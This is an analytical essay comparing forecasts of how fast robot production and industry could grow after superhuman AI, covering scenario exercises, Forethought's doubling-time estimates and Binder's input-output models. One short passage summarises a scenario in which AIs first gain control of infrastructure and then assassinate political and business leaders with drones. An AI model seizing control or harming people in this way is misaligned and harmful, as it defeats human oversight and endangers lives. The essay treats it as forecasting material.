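The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote the five scenarios in *The future of AI* for policymakers. In one of them, "Arms race", weapons come before superhuman AI. The American government and three AI companies run a secret joint project. By mid-2028, drones carry small AI models on board, so they can fly and fight without a network connection. Projections in the story put superhuman AI a little later, before 2029.

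In one ending, Chinese troops land on Taiwan in August 2028. Thousands of American drones launch from warehouses where they were hidden, and swarms sink aircraft carriers within hours. No industrial explosion has happened. Ordinary factories built the drones beforehand, and there are only thousands of them. The armed forces still depend on data centres for planning and command, so China attacks those.

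"Take-off" is closer to *AI 2027*. Superintelligent agents become widely available in January 2029, and better AI solves the software problems that had held robots back. By the end of that year, China and the United States have opened their first large robot factories, each able to make tens of thousands of humanoids a month, along with military and logistics robots.

Denain and Rivière estimate that a new plant can be built within a year in China but not in most Western countries. The American factory would therefore have to be a converted car plant, or builders would have to start on it well before the arrival of the AI that makes its robots useful. Matching the output in *AI 2027* would still take 20 such factories, each making 50,000 robots a month.

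One ending of "Take-off" also has a longer military lag. The AIs wait until early 2032, three years after their release, to assassinate political and business leaders with bird-sized drones, because they first want control of enough economic, military and digital infrastructure. The other three scenarios, which cover a technical plateau, a few dominant companies and international diplomacy, give no date for a robot buildout.

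Put side by side, the dated stories look like this:

| Scenario | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations, "Arms race" | AI writes most software, but is not yet superhuman (late 2027) | Thousands of autonomous drones in combat (August 2028) | Under 1 year |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Take-off" | Superintelligent agents on release (January 2029) | First factories making tens of thousands of humanoids a month (end of 2029) | About 1 year |
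| LessWrong scenario to 2040 | AI far beyond people at maths and code (around 2030) | 40 million humanoids made in a year (2033) | About 3 years |
| LessWrong scenario to 2040 | The same | Millions of robot soldiers and a working missile defence (2034) | About 4 years |
| romeo, slow branch | AI automates all coding (January 2033) | Superintelligence directs nearly a billion robots (late 2035) | Nearly 3 years |
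| romeo, slow branch | Superintelligence (June 2035) | Robots and drones double monthly (late 2035) | Under 6 months |

### Where the differences come from

Much of the spread in lags comes from when robots become competent. If they learn to do useful work years before superhuman AI, as in romeo's story, companies have already built factories that the AI can use. If they become competent at the same time as superhuman AI arrives, as in "Take-off", the lag includes the time to build the first factories. In the LessWrong scenario they become competent later, so the lag also includes several years of gathering data. A forecaster who is confident about superhuman AI but unsure about robot control should be unsure about the lag by several years.

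The writers also disagree about how far AI labour can replace experiments and physical trials. The LessWrong scenario has AI doubling the speed of robotics, *AI 2027* speeds up factory conversion fivefold, and Aschenbrenner fits a century of science into a decade, a tenfold speed-up. These multipliers apply to different activities, and none was measured in a programme to develop and produce a new weapon, but the forecast depends heavily on which one is used. If such a programme took eight years at human speed, it would take four years at twice the speed, about 19 months at five times and under ten months at ten times.

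Government policy matters in nearly every story. *AI 2027* has special economic zones, and in "Take-off" the President offers to clear legal obstacles to using AI if the leading company releases its best model. In the LessWrong scenario, most rules stay in place and output still quadruples each year, which suggests its writer thinks regulation mainly delays the start, by a few years, and slows later growth less. In romeo's story, American policies against wind and solar power leave the country short of electricity, and American companies build more computing capacity abroad than at home in 2028.

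China's factories help the leader in AI only if that leader is China. According to romeo, a fast takeoff favours the United States, which starts with more computing power, while a slow one gives China time to use its robots and catch up in chips. In "Arms race", China keeps its advantage in drone hardware, manufacturing and electricity, but falls behind in AI and loses the early exchanges. In the LessWrong scenario, the American robot boom starts slightly earlier than the Chinese one and wipes out China's lead in industrial robots. The story explains this surprising turn less fully than the growth that follows. A scenario that put the best AI and the largest industrial base in the same country from the start could reasonably be faster than any of these.

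### What a story can and cannot show

Writing a scenario forces a forecaster to put events in order without gaps. This can show that the events are consistent with each other and which of them must happen quickly. The bare claim that superintelligence leads to robot armies shows neither. The Taiwan war requires no fast manufacturing, while the American half of "Take-off" requires a factory in under a year and the Chinese victory of 2035 requires a decade of extraordinary growth in robot production.

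Writing a scenario can also change the writer's mind. romeo's story assumed a date by which China would master advanced chip-making equipment. At first romeo considered that timing a middling guess, but after finishing the story and checking the assumption, romeo judged it fairly optimistic.

The Centre for Future Generations chose its five scenarios partly because they were thought-provoking and different from one another, so that officials could test a policy against several futures. It calls its numerical projections directional. Because it chose the scenarios partly for variety, we can infer little about which is likely, and nothing about the chance of robot factories from how many of the five include them.

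Agreement between scenarios is weak evidence too, because the writers know one another's work. The Centre thanks Kokotajlo, Lifland and Tom Davidson of Forethought, among others, for input or feedback. Kokotajlo also commented on romeo's endings.

A more basic objection is that each event added to a story makes the whole story less probable. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. Yet readers tend to find a detailed story more probable, because a named company, a date and a committee vote help them picture the outcome.

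The workshop instructions that romeo reproduces from the early work on *AI 2027* include a reply to this objection. Under these instructions, the writer imagines a critic who complains that the scenario makes too many unjustified assumptions, and asks that critic for an alternative that is equally specific and more likely. By this test, the scenario succeeds if the critic can't offer one.

This is a fair defence of writing scenarios. Any detailed account of the future is improbable, including the one that comes true, and a critic who offers no alternative is relying on a story too vague to check. But the test compares one detailed story with another. Forecasting the lag requires the combined probability of all the stories with the same lag.

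The difference favours short forecasts. Suppose a buildout has five steps that normally take three months each, and each step has a one-in-five chance of taking a year instead. The most likely single story, in which every step is on time and the buildout takes 15 months, has a 33% chance. Any particular story with one late step has about an 8% chance, so the on-time story easily passes the workshop's test. Yet at least one step runs late two times out of three, and the average buildout takes 24 months, because a three-month step can overrun by nine months but cannot finish nine months early.

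## Forethought's estimate that robots could double about once a year

*AI 2027* and Forethought both estimate that a robot economy would double in about a year. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar explain Forethought's estimate in *The Industrial Explosion*, a note they published in May 2025 to get feedback. They reach the figure through two short calculations, each with one or two large adjustments.

### Three stages

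In the first stage, AI directs human workers through their phones, much as in *AI 2027*. It also uses recordings of their work to improve the layout of whole factories and to keep large projects on schedule. This needs no new robots, so it could begin soon after the intelligence explosion.

Davidson and Hadshar think it could raise physical output about tenfold, and build that figure from three parts:

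| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | In manual jobs, roughly the best worker in 700 produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | 2 | People leave office jobs that AI now does |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. Forethought allows that AI-directed workers could outperform today's best workers, but it is cautious about firms because better management cannot quickly replace old equipment.

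A tenfold gain still looks too high for the early months. A stamping press runs at about the same speed whoever loads it, and a plant that already works two eight-hour shifts can gain at most 50% by running all night. Most of the gain would have to wait for more presses. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had earlier suggested a gain of five to ten times, called that a naive view that ignores the time needed to build new tools for the workers. The timing matters because a tenfold gain equals more than three years of growth at one doubling a year.

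In the second stage, robots gradually take over the physical work, and people keep the tasks they still do relatively well. Many of the first robots would be humanoid, because existing equipment is designed for human hands. Later factories could be designed without that constraint. Once robots can do every job in the chain, including making robots, the number of human workers no longer limits growth. The one-year doubling time describes the start of this stage.

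The third stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build almost any structure. Small objects have more surface area for their weight, so they can take in material faster, and bacteria copy themselves faster than large animals do. The engineer Eric Drexler made the case for such machines in *Nanosystems* (1992). Researchers still dispute whether the chemistry would work, and Shulman prefers not to base his argument on nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar add that people could choose to stop before any of these stages.

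### What factories could replace in a year

The first calculation treats manufacturing as one large machine that makes machines:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

Value added is what a factory sells minus the materials and services it buys. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of it in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would need about 2.1 years to produce the value of their own capital. Davidson and Hadshar took both numbers from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis but mistakenly printed them in billions, which would put value added at about $200 a year for each of the country's 13 million or so manufacturing workers. This error doesn't change the ratio. Their summary table also inverts the formula, but their worked figures use it correctly.

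Forethought then adjusts this two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and labour makes up roughly half of the cost of new capital, but automated factories could run day and night. The largest adjustment is for better management by superhuman AI, which might make the machines two to four times as productive. This brings the estimate to a year or less.

The simple ratio leaves out two effects. New machines can start making more machines before the whole stock has doubled, which speeds growth up. The start-up delay of each new factory slows it down. If manufacturers reinvested everything and nothing wore out, the annual growth rate g would satisfy

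g = (value added ÷ capital) × e^(−g × construction time)

and the doubling time would be 0.69 ÷ g. With the American figures, this gives the following doubling times in years:

| Time to build a factory | Today's productivity | Twice as productive | Four times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The estimate of about a year passes this check only if the management gain is included. Without it, the doubling time is between one and a half and two years. Davidson and Hadshar derive the gain from the first stage, where better workers and better firms together give a factor of six, and reduce it because new factories are hard to build quickly. Nobody has measured what superhuman management would do for a factory, so their figure for the gain is as much a guess as the fivefold speed-up in *AI 2027*.

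The ratio also covers only manufacturing, but a robot factory buys steel and electricity, and mines and power stations need more capital per dollar of value added than most factories do. The manufacturing total includes bakeries and clothing plants, few of which could make a machine tool. Binder deals with both problems by modelling each industry separately. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, a summary of an interview with him, reports that his model gives roughly annual doubling if labour is free. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the value-added method.

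### How soon a robot pays for itself

The second calculation goes back at least to June 2023, when Shulman, then an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave Dwarkesh Patel an interview titled *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Like Todd later, he estimated that converted car plants could make a billion robots a year. He then asked how quickly such robots could reproduce. If a robot costs $50,000 and does a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work a year, it pays for itself within months.

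Forethought imagines that capable humanoid robots suddenly become available tomorrow. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Five months is too short because a robot's price covers only a small part of its factory's cost, which accountants spread over perhaps ten years of production. If the robot population has to double in one year, the economy needs a new set of factories for that year's robots, and the factory cost per robot rises about tenfold. Building faster raises the cost further. A factory normally takes one or two years to build, and doubling every five months would mean finishing new ones in weeks.

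These costs fall as the doubling time lengthens, so there is a point at which robots can just cover them. Suppose half of the $100,000 is the charge for factories and equipment, spread over ten years. For a doubling time of T years, in thousands of dollars:

240 × T = 50 + 50 × (10 ÷ T)

This gives a T of about 1.6 years. T ranges from 1.1 years if the factory charge is a fifth of the price to 2 years if it is the whole price. Davidson and Hadshar reach the same range of one to two years with a looser argument.

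They then shorten the doubling time again, arguing that perhaps half of a robot's cost pays for human cognitive work, such as engineering and management, which AI would do almost for free. They conclude that this could halve the doubling time, to a year or less. The equation gives a smaller reduction. Removing the $50,000 of labour in the example reduces T only from 1.6 years to 1.4, because at that speed the factories cost more than $300,000 per robot. With the smaller factory charge, T falls from 1.1 years to just under 1.

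The payback method therefore gives a doubling time of about 1 to 1.5 years, without counting any improvement in how well factories run. This is probably a slight overestimate, because the method counts each factory's full cost against its first round of robots, although the factory would go on working. Shulman also raised the capital cost tenfold, but he expected mass production, better designs and free cognitive labour to reduce other costs by about as much. He estimated that the first doubling would take less than a year and later ones would take months.

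Davidson and Hadshar give less weight to this method than to the first. They expect the real transition to be faster than the imaginary one, because people would help and manufacturers could convert existing factories before building new ones. They also point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years. These products drew on the rest of the economy for steel, chips and workers, so their growth is better evidence of how fast demand can redirect industry than of how fast industry can copy itself.

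In the note's main text, the first doubling takes about a year, "rather than a month or a decade", but the appendix ends with an estimate of a few years. If robots doubled every three years instead of every year, growing from 1 million to 100 million would take about 20 years instead of 6.6.

### Prices and physical limits

Both calculations are in dollars, but a robot economy grows by making physical things such as gears, cables and furnaces. When Patel remarked that payback time was a financial return, Shulman agreed that the financial and physical returns would diverge and that the physical one mattered. The $240,000 reflects what employers pay for human work while workers are scarce. As robots multiplied, that pay would fall and the payback time would lengthen, even if each robot did as much work per day as before. Shulman therefore left out wages and estimated the remaining costs, mainly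 raw materials, robot time and equipment. He still got a doubling time of less than a year, but those estimates were also in dollars.

Shulman used energy as a more physical check a year later in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. The best solar panels take less than a year to generate the energy used to make them, and thin-film panels in an equatorial desert take about eight months. Rapid growth lengthens this time, because the energy used to build a panel factory is spread over fewer panels. Panels would also have to power the rest of the robot economy, and if that took half their output, the eight months would become 16.

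With current technology, solar power alone would probably keep the doubling time above a year. Shulman expects panels to improve about tenfold, and he thinks enough further progress would allow energy supply to double in a month. But the cost of solar panels took 70 years to fall from around $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1. A robot economy that depended on the next tenfold gain would have to get it within its first few doublings or use another source of power.

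Another problem is that the payback calculation uses the price of one more robot in today's small market. If every manufacturer tried to expand at once, they would bid against each other for the same gears, and the price of a robot would rise. Forethought answers that growth would at first come from moving existing factories to robot production, and that robots would be cheaper to make by the time those factories were full. This is a good answer for buildings, presses and general machine shops, but a weaker one for parts that only a few specialised plants can make.

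Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that raw materials would run short. Past predictions of shortage, such as peak oil, have mostly been wrong, because producers found substitutes, used less or mined poorer ores. But they did this while the world economy was doubling about every 20 years. With annual doublings, they would have to adapt about 20 times as fast. Davidson and Hadshar consider resources an important area for further research.

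### Learning by building

An experience curve relates a product's cost to the amount that manufacturers have made. In many industries, cost falls by roughly the same percentage each time total production doubles. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories and workers can make twice as many, and the growth rate of the robot population doubles. The note collects estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve the cost:

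| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest, which gives no raw data | 1 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |

Davidson and Hadshar exclude chips as an outlier and estimate that the doubling time halves over one to five doublings. If the first doubling took a year and the doubling time then fell steadily, a thousandfold increase would take about four and a half years if it halved every three doublings and nearly six if it halved every five. At a constant rate, it would take ten years.

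Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion humanoids, if each used as much power as a human body. The world has made fewer than 100,000, so reaching that limit would take about 30 doublings. At the whole-economy rate, all 30 would happen within five years, and the last would take less than a day. At the fastest rate in their range, where one doubling halves the cost, the robot population would eventually double in under a second. No factory could do that, so the fastest curve must stop holding well before the limit, and the slower ones may too.

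One reason to expect this is that practice helps most with new products. Humanoids are new, so the total number ever made can double quickly. Manufacturers have made steel, cement and machine tools for more than a century, so a robot economy would have to grow very large before it doubled all the steel ever made. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that their estimate for the limit covers only robots, and that any other kind of capital that got cheaper more slowly could hold back the rest.

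The historical curves also don't separate savings due to the number of units from savings due to time. Production usually grew over years or decades, while engineers did research, watched machines fail and redesigned them. If robots doubled every month, engineers would have only a month to learn from each generation. A larger robot population would help by allowing more experiments at once. Some of the estimates in the note measure research spending instead of units, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that spending on robot research would double whenever the robot population did. More spending helps with tests that engineers can run side by side. A bearing that has to last five years takes longer to test, though engineers can speed up some wear tests with heavier loads or higher temperatures.

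### Flies, rats and weekly doubling

Forethought uses animals to estimate how fast robots might eventually double. At 29°C a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. A pair could in principle become 202 adults in eight days, doubling in a little over a day. Rat populations in good conditions double in about six weeks. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar set them aside as too simple to build complex machines. They conclude that robot doublings could eventually take days or weeks.

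The fly and the rat, like the insects and algae in the notes to *AI 2027*, are evidence of what is physically possible, not of what engineers can build, and neither can make steel or computer chips. Laboratory fruit flies eat food that other organisms have already made, which is like giving a robot factory finished components. Shulman similarly notes that the fastest-growing bacteria need abundant food and ideal conditions. Organisms that live on sunlight are a fairer comparison. By his figures, some cyanobacteria double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days.

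Davidson and Hadshar call doubling times of days or weeks an upper bound on speed, but biology doesn't set such a bound. Evolution didn't select for the fastest possible factory, so machines might reproduce faster than flies. They might also never come close to that speed if they needed rare metals, high temperatures and thousands of different parts.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, objected that larger and more complicated organisms double more slowly. Human populations grow by about 4% a year even in very good conditions, and an economy that makes computer chips might similarly need years to double. Shulman accepted the trend but attributed much of it to food and learning. Farmers have bred chickens that, with unlimited feed, outgrow an adult wild chicken in six weeks. People also spend years educating each child, while a company can copy a trained AI onto every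 new machine. Shulman's point about learning is convincing. The chicken example shows that food limits growth, but it does little to address Wiblin's worry about how many different materials an economy needs, because a chicken needs only feed and water.

In January 2026, Davidson discussed the subject again with his colleague William MacAskill in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation of nearly three hours. It covers the argument for weekly doubling times, the limits set by natural resources, and reasons to think the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. The third stage is now called "atomically precise manufacturing", a narrower name for the same idea. Weekly doubling could last only about seven months, because the Earth's limit is 30 doublings away.

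Forethought also discusses why an economy twice the size of its rival's might have a technological lead of 30 years, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at 2.3% a year takes 30 years to double, which may be where the figure comes from. The comparison works if the larger economy grew by inventing better machines. If it grew by building more of the same factories, it would have twice as many drones as its rival, but they would be no more advanced.

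## Input-output models of a fully automated economy

Forethought's main calculation treats American manufacturing as a single sector that makes machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, divides that sector into several hundred industries. He uses government records of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work. Apart from this automation, the first two parts of the series keep technology fixed, with factories making steel, cement and lorries as American factories did in 2017.

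### The tables and the von Neumann growth rate

An input-output table shows how much each industry bought from every other industry in a year. The entries for aluminium smelting include electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers, a process so slow that the latest detailed tables cover 2017.

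The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output modeling in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, as Binder recounts. Military planners then used it to study how quickly industry could rearm for a war with the Soviet Union.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest rate at which an economy described in this way can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. This is called the von Neumann growth rate. An economy reaches it only when its industries are the right size relative to one another, because extra steel is useless without workshops to turn it into machines.

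An invented economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. Machine shops make machines, steel mills make steel, and both need machines to operate:

- A machine in a shop makes 2 new machines a year, each from 10 tonnes of steel.
- A machine in a mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

To make one new machine a year, this economy needs half a machine in a shop and one in a mill, or 1.5 in all. If it has 300 machines, with 100 in shops and 200 in mills, it makes 200 new ones a year. Thirty of these replace worn-out machines, and the other 170 add 57% to the stock:

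g = 1 ÷ 1.5 − 0.1 ≈ 0.57 a year

If new machines start work as soon as the shops finish them, the stock doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.2 years. The stock grows more slowly under any other split of machines between mills and shops. With 150 machines in each, for example, the mills make only 1,500 tonnes of steel, so half the shop machines stand idle and the stock grows by 40%. The von Neumann rate of this economy is therefore 0.57.

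Binder does the same for 398 real industries and adds two more, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. Each industry then buys robots and computing power instead of paying workers.

### Growth with the methods of 2017

Binder gets a growth rate of 0.56 a year if plants keep their current hours, which means doubling in about 15 months. If every plant ran day and night, stopping only for maintenance and tool changes, the rate would be 0.79 and doubling would take ten and a half months. These figures come from a May 2026 revision, which made his assumptions about robots and computing more realistic and lowered the growth rates somewhat. They are close to Forethought's estimate of about one doubling a year. He found comparable rates for other rich countries using coarser tables. He could not find reliable tables for China, but expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese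 industry relies more on labour.

Binder then adds costs one at a time, which gives the following growth rates and doubling times:

| Costs included | Growth a year, current hours | Doubling time | Growth a year, day and night | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mines and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
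| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Robots and computing cost little in the central case. A $30,000 robot that works all year in place of people paid $30 an hour covers its price in about six weeks. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of a data centre, and replaces more than a hundred office workers.

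The server figure assumes that matching a human brain takes a thousand trillion calculations per second (one petaflop per second). Plausible estimates span a ten-thousandfold range. If matching a brain took 100 times as much computation, a server would replace only one or two workers and would take nearly five years to pay for itself, even with free electricity.

Binder tests a milder case, in which robots cost ten times as much and AI workers need ten times as much computing. With plants running day and night, the growth rate in his table falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the doubling time rises by about 70%, to 1.5 years. Binder nevertheless writes in a later article that a tenfold rise in these costs would not change the growth rate significantly.

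Ore depletion slows growth only slightly. Copper is the hardest case among the main metals. Its ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would require mining about as much again. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. Because mining is such a small part of the economy, this extra equipment lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02.

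Oil is a harder limit. The world has extracted about half of its recoverable oil and has roughly 1,500 billion barrels left. By Binder's estimate, doubling the world's capital would use 700 to 1,000 billion of them. A fivefold economy would need at least 2,500 billion, more than remains. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so quadrupling its economy alone would add about three-quarters as much capital as the world has now and use perhaps half the remaining oil. Oil could therefore stop a worldwide industrial explosion after a few doublings, but it probably wouldn't stop an American one in its first few years.

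Coal and gas could last much longer, although burning them at that scale would severely damage the climate. If the economy ran on electricity instead, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 with solar power and four-hour batteries, or to 0.50 with nuclear power, both at costs projected for 2030. At these rates, the economy would double in about a year and a half. A reader pointed out that four hours of storage isn't enough for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed. With enough batteries, an economy running on solar power would grow more slowly still.

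The construction delays in the table are averages. Builders buy materials gradually, so the average dollar is spent about halfway through construction. Even an average delay of two years for buildings, which implies projects of about four years, leaves a growth rate of about 0.48 per year and a doubling time under 18 months. Binder wrote the technical appendices behind these estimates with a lot of help from AI, and describes them as less polished than the main text.

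Consumption slows growth more than any physical factor in the table. The last row uses a standard formula for how much a society saves, which leaves roughly half of output for reinvestment. Binder expects competition to push saving higher. In his example, two countries of equal size could both grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests all its output and the other only half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. In an interview with Forethought, he argues that competition makes it hard for any country to choose slow growth.

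### The first doubling

All these growth rates apply to an economy whose industries are already in the best proportions. Machinery would make up 17% of that economy's output, compared with about 1% in the United States today. Primary metals would rise from 0.6% to nearly 7%, and construction from about 5% to nearly 20%, while robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4%.

The invented economy grows much more slowly when its machines are in the wrong proportions. Suppose 240 of its 300 machines make consumer goods, 40 work in mills and 20 work in shops. The shops make 40 machines a year and 30 of those replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows by about 3% a year, not far from growth in a rich country today. If the government keeps consumer goods output at its present level and sends every spare machine to the shops and mills, the stock takes 5.1 years to double. The next doubling takes 1.9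 years and the one after that 1.5, approaching the 1.2 years of the balanced economy.

Binder uses a simpler version of this argument before turning to real industries. Investors start a fully automated sector from nothing, by diverting a share f of the country's present output, Y, into it every year. The sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at the von Neumann rate, g. If K is its capital, then

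growth of K per year = g × K + f × Y

After t years, the sector's capital is

K = (f × Y ÷ g) × (e^(g × t) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If every dollar of annual output needs k dollars of capital, that happens when K = k × Y. Solving for t gives

t = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + g × k ÷ f)

Binder sets the upper limit for f at 13%, the share of American output that goes into structures, equipment and housing. With a growth rate of 0.6 and three dollars of capital for each dollar of annual output, which are reasonable values for the United States, the formula gives 4.5 years at 13% and 12.5 years at 0.1%. Binder's rounded answers are five and twelve years. Doubling the investment share to 26% would shorten the time by only about a year, because f is inside the logarithm.

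The formula slightly overestimates how long the sector takes to match the old economy. It assumes three dollars of capital per dollar of output, so each dollar of capital produces only 33 cents a year. But a sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its output must produce 60 cents a year per dollar of capital. If it produced 60 cents, it would match the old economy after 3.6 years.

In the second part of the series, Binder models the change industry by industry, using 71 broader industries to keep the calculation manageable. An imaginary planner decides where each year's investment goes, but may not let anyone's consumption fall. He measures progress by energy output, because every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital. Machinery and metals double within months, while energy takes years:

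| Assumption | Energy output doubles | Quadruples | Reaches eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants keep their current hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Plants run day and night | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

The table leaves out construction delays. With an average delay of a few months, the doubling time rises from 2.4 years to about four. With a six-month delay and only half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30% reinvested, the first takes 6.7 years. Binder's overall estimate is four to five years. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster.

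With plants running day and night, the model has about 20 million robots in the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder considers the early numbers broadly consistent with Denain and Rivière's estimates of how many humanoids factories could make in 2030, after allowing for a delay while the first robot factories open. Most of these robots would work in industry. If an army took one in twenty, it would have a million robots after four years.

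The slow start also weakens the claim that a two-year lead means four times the production. That holds if the economy doubles every year, but in Binder's model with current hours, the leader's energy output takes 6.2 years to quadruple. By then, a rival that started two years later would have almost doubled its output, so the leader would produce about twice as much energy as the rival. Machine tools and metals grow faster than energy, so the leader might gain an advantage in weapons earlier.

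### Why converting old factories saves only months

Binder also lets the planner demolish existing buildings and equipment and reuse their parts. Even if no material were lost in the process, energy output would double only a few months sooner. Most existing capital makes things that people still need, and the planner cannot reduce people's consumption. Much of the rest is housing, which is no use for building factories. Letting people put off buying cars and other durable goods makes almost no difference, since these are less than 2% of consumption.

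This appears to contradict the forecasts in *AI 2027* and by Todd that converted car plants will provide a large early boost. But a robot army needs far fewer resources than a new power grid. At $30,000 each, a million robots a month would cost $360 billion a year, a little over 1% of American output. A country could switch from making cars to making that many robots with little effect on when its energy output doubles.

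Converting factories could therefore bring forward the first few million robots by years, even if Binder is right that it would bring forward an industrial explosion by only months. The robots that converted plants could make would matter more than growth in energy and metals for a war in the first year or two, but less in a longer contest, because energy and metals limit how many factories and weapons a country can add.

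Binder's model is of little use for judging how hard the conversion would be. When the planner scraps a car plant, its machinery counts as a certain dollar value of new machinery, of whatever kind the economy needs, so the model overstates how much of the plant a robot maker could reuse.

### Faster methods and physical limits

Keeping the methods of 2017 is a cautious assumption, since engineers chose them for expensive workers and low interest rates. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how much faster the economy could grow if it used known methods that suited robots better. He makes four changes:

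- **Remove what exists only for people.** Automated firms would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Binder is most confident about this change.
- **Run every plant better.** The most productive tenth of plants make at least about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder credits about a third of the gap to things AI could supply, such as better management.
- **Build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.** If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold in the 30-year life of a machine. Long before the machine wears out, it is a negligible part of the stock.
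- **Use more labour and less machinery.** Binder estimates that robots and computing would cost about 8% of a human worker's wage.

With the first change alone and very fast construction, growth reaches 0.88 a year. With all four changes, it reaches 1.28 to 1.41 a year, a doubling time of about six months. These figures are less certain than those in the first part because nobody has built long supply chains around short-lived equipment or labour this cheap.

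Binder's method gives a much smaller gain from better management than other forecasts do, roughly 15% in manufacturing and 10% elsewhere. Forethought uses a factor of two to four for factories under superhuman management. Binder's estimate may be too low if superhuman managers could outdo today's best plants, but it suggests that catching up with those plants would achieve far less than Forethought expects.

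Allowing older production methods raises the growth estimate more. The von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 because manufacturers replaced workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill needs more workers than a modern one but less equipment per tonne, an advantage if labour were nearly free. Binder lets the model choose the cheapest method for 97 products from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Combined with the first three changes, this gives growth of 1.69 to 1.84 a year. The comparison is less reliable for complicated products, since a machine tool from 1987 is not the same as one from 2017. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, at which output doubles every four to eight months.

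When growth is this fast, construction delays cancel much of the gain from more productive machines. If new capacity always took six months to start producing, making the machines four times as productive would raise the growth rate only from 0.70 to 1.71. Beyond a certain point, shortening the delay raises growth more than improving the machines does.

In the fourth part, Binder asks how fast energy supply could grow with better technology. As in Shulman's solar calculation, the limit is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. If today's economy ran on solar power, the electricity industry would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own equipment, which limits the growth rate to 0.64 per year. Binder therefore designs panels as thin plastic film that workers unroll on the ground, like the sheeting farmers use to suppress weeds. The panels last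 one year instead of 25. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, this system would take about ten days to produce the energy used to make it.

Once Binder includes the energy needed to build the factories and the time needed to move materials, the shortest doubling time for energy supply is about ten days to a month. Binder's design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale and a battery catalyst tested for only hundreds of hours. Binder used AI models to help design the system and size its factories, so engineers should check the numbers before anyone relies on them.

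The limit covers only energy. With today's methods, even free energy would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would limit growth. Robots and computer chips need even longer supply chains, and Binder says they are harder to analyse from basic physics. An engineer who commented on the series thought factories could double in about five weeks if everything in them were a fifth of the usual size, because smaller machines finish most processes sooner. The engineer made exceptions for some equipment, including ovens and electric motors.

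### The dispute over computer chips

In the sharpest objection to the first part, a reader thought that doubling production of the most advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling the economy every year. Chip plants are very complicated and have long lead times, and more money might not make them expand much faster. The reader suggested that the shortage might appear only at the fourth doubling, and still expected fairly fast growth overall.

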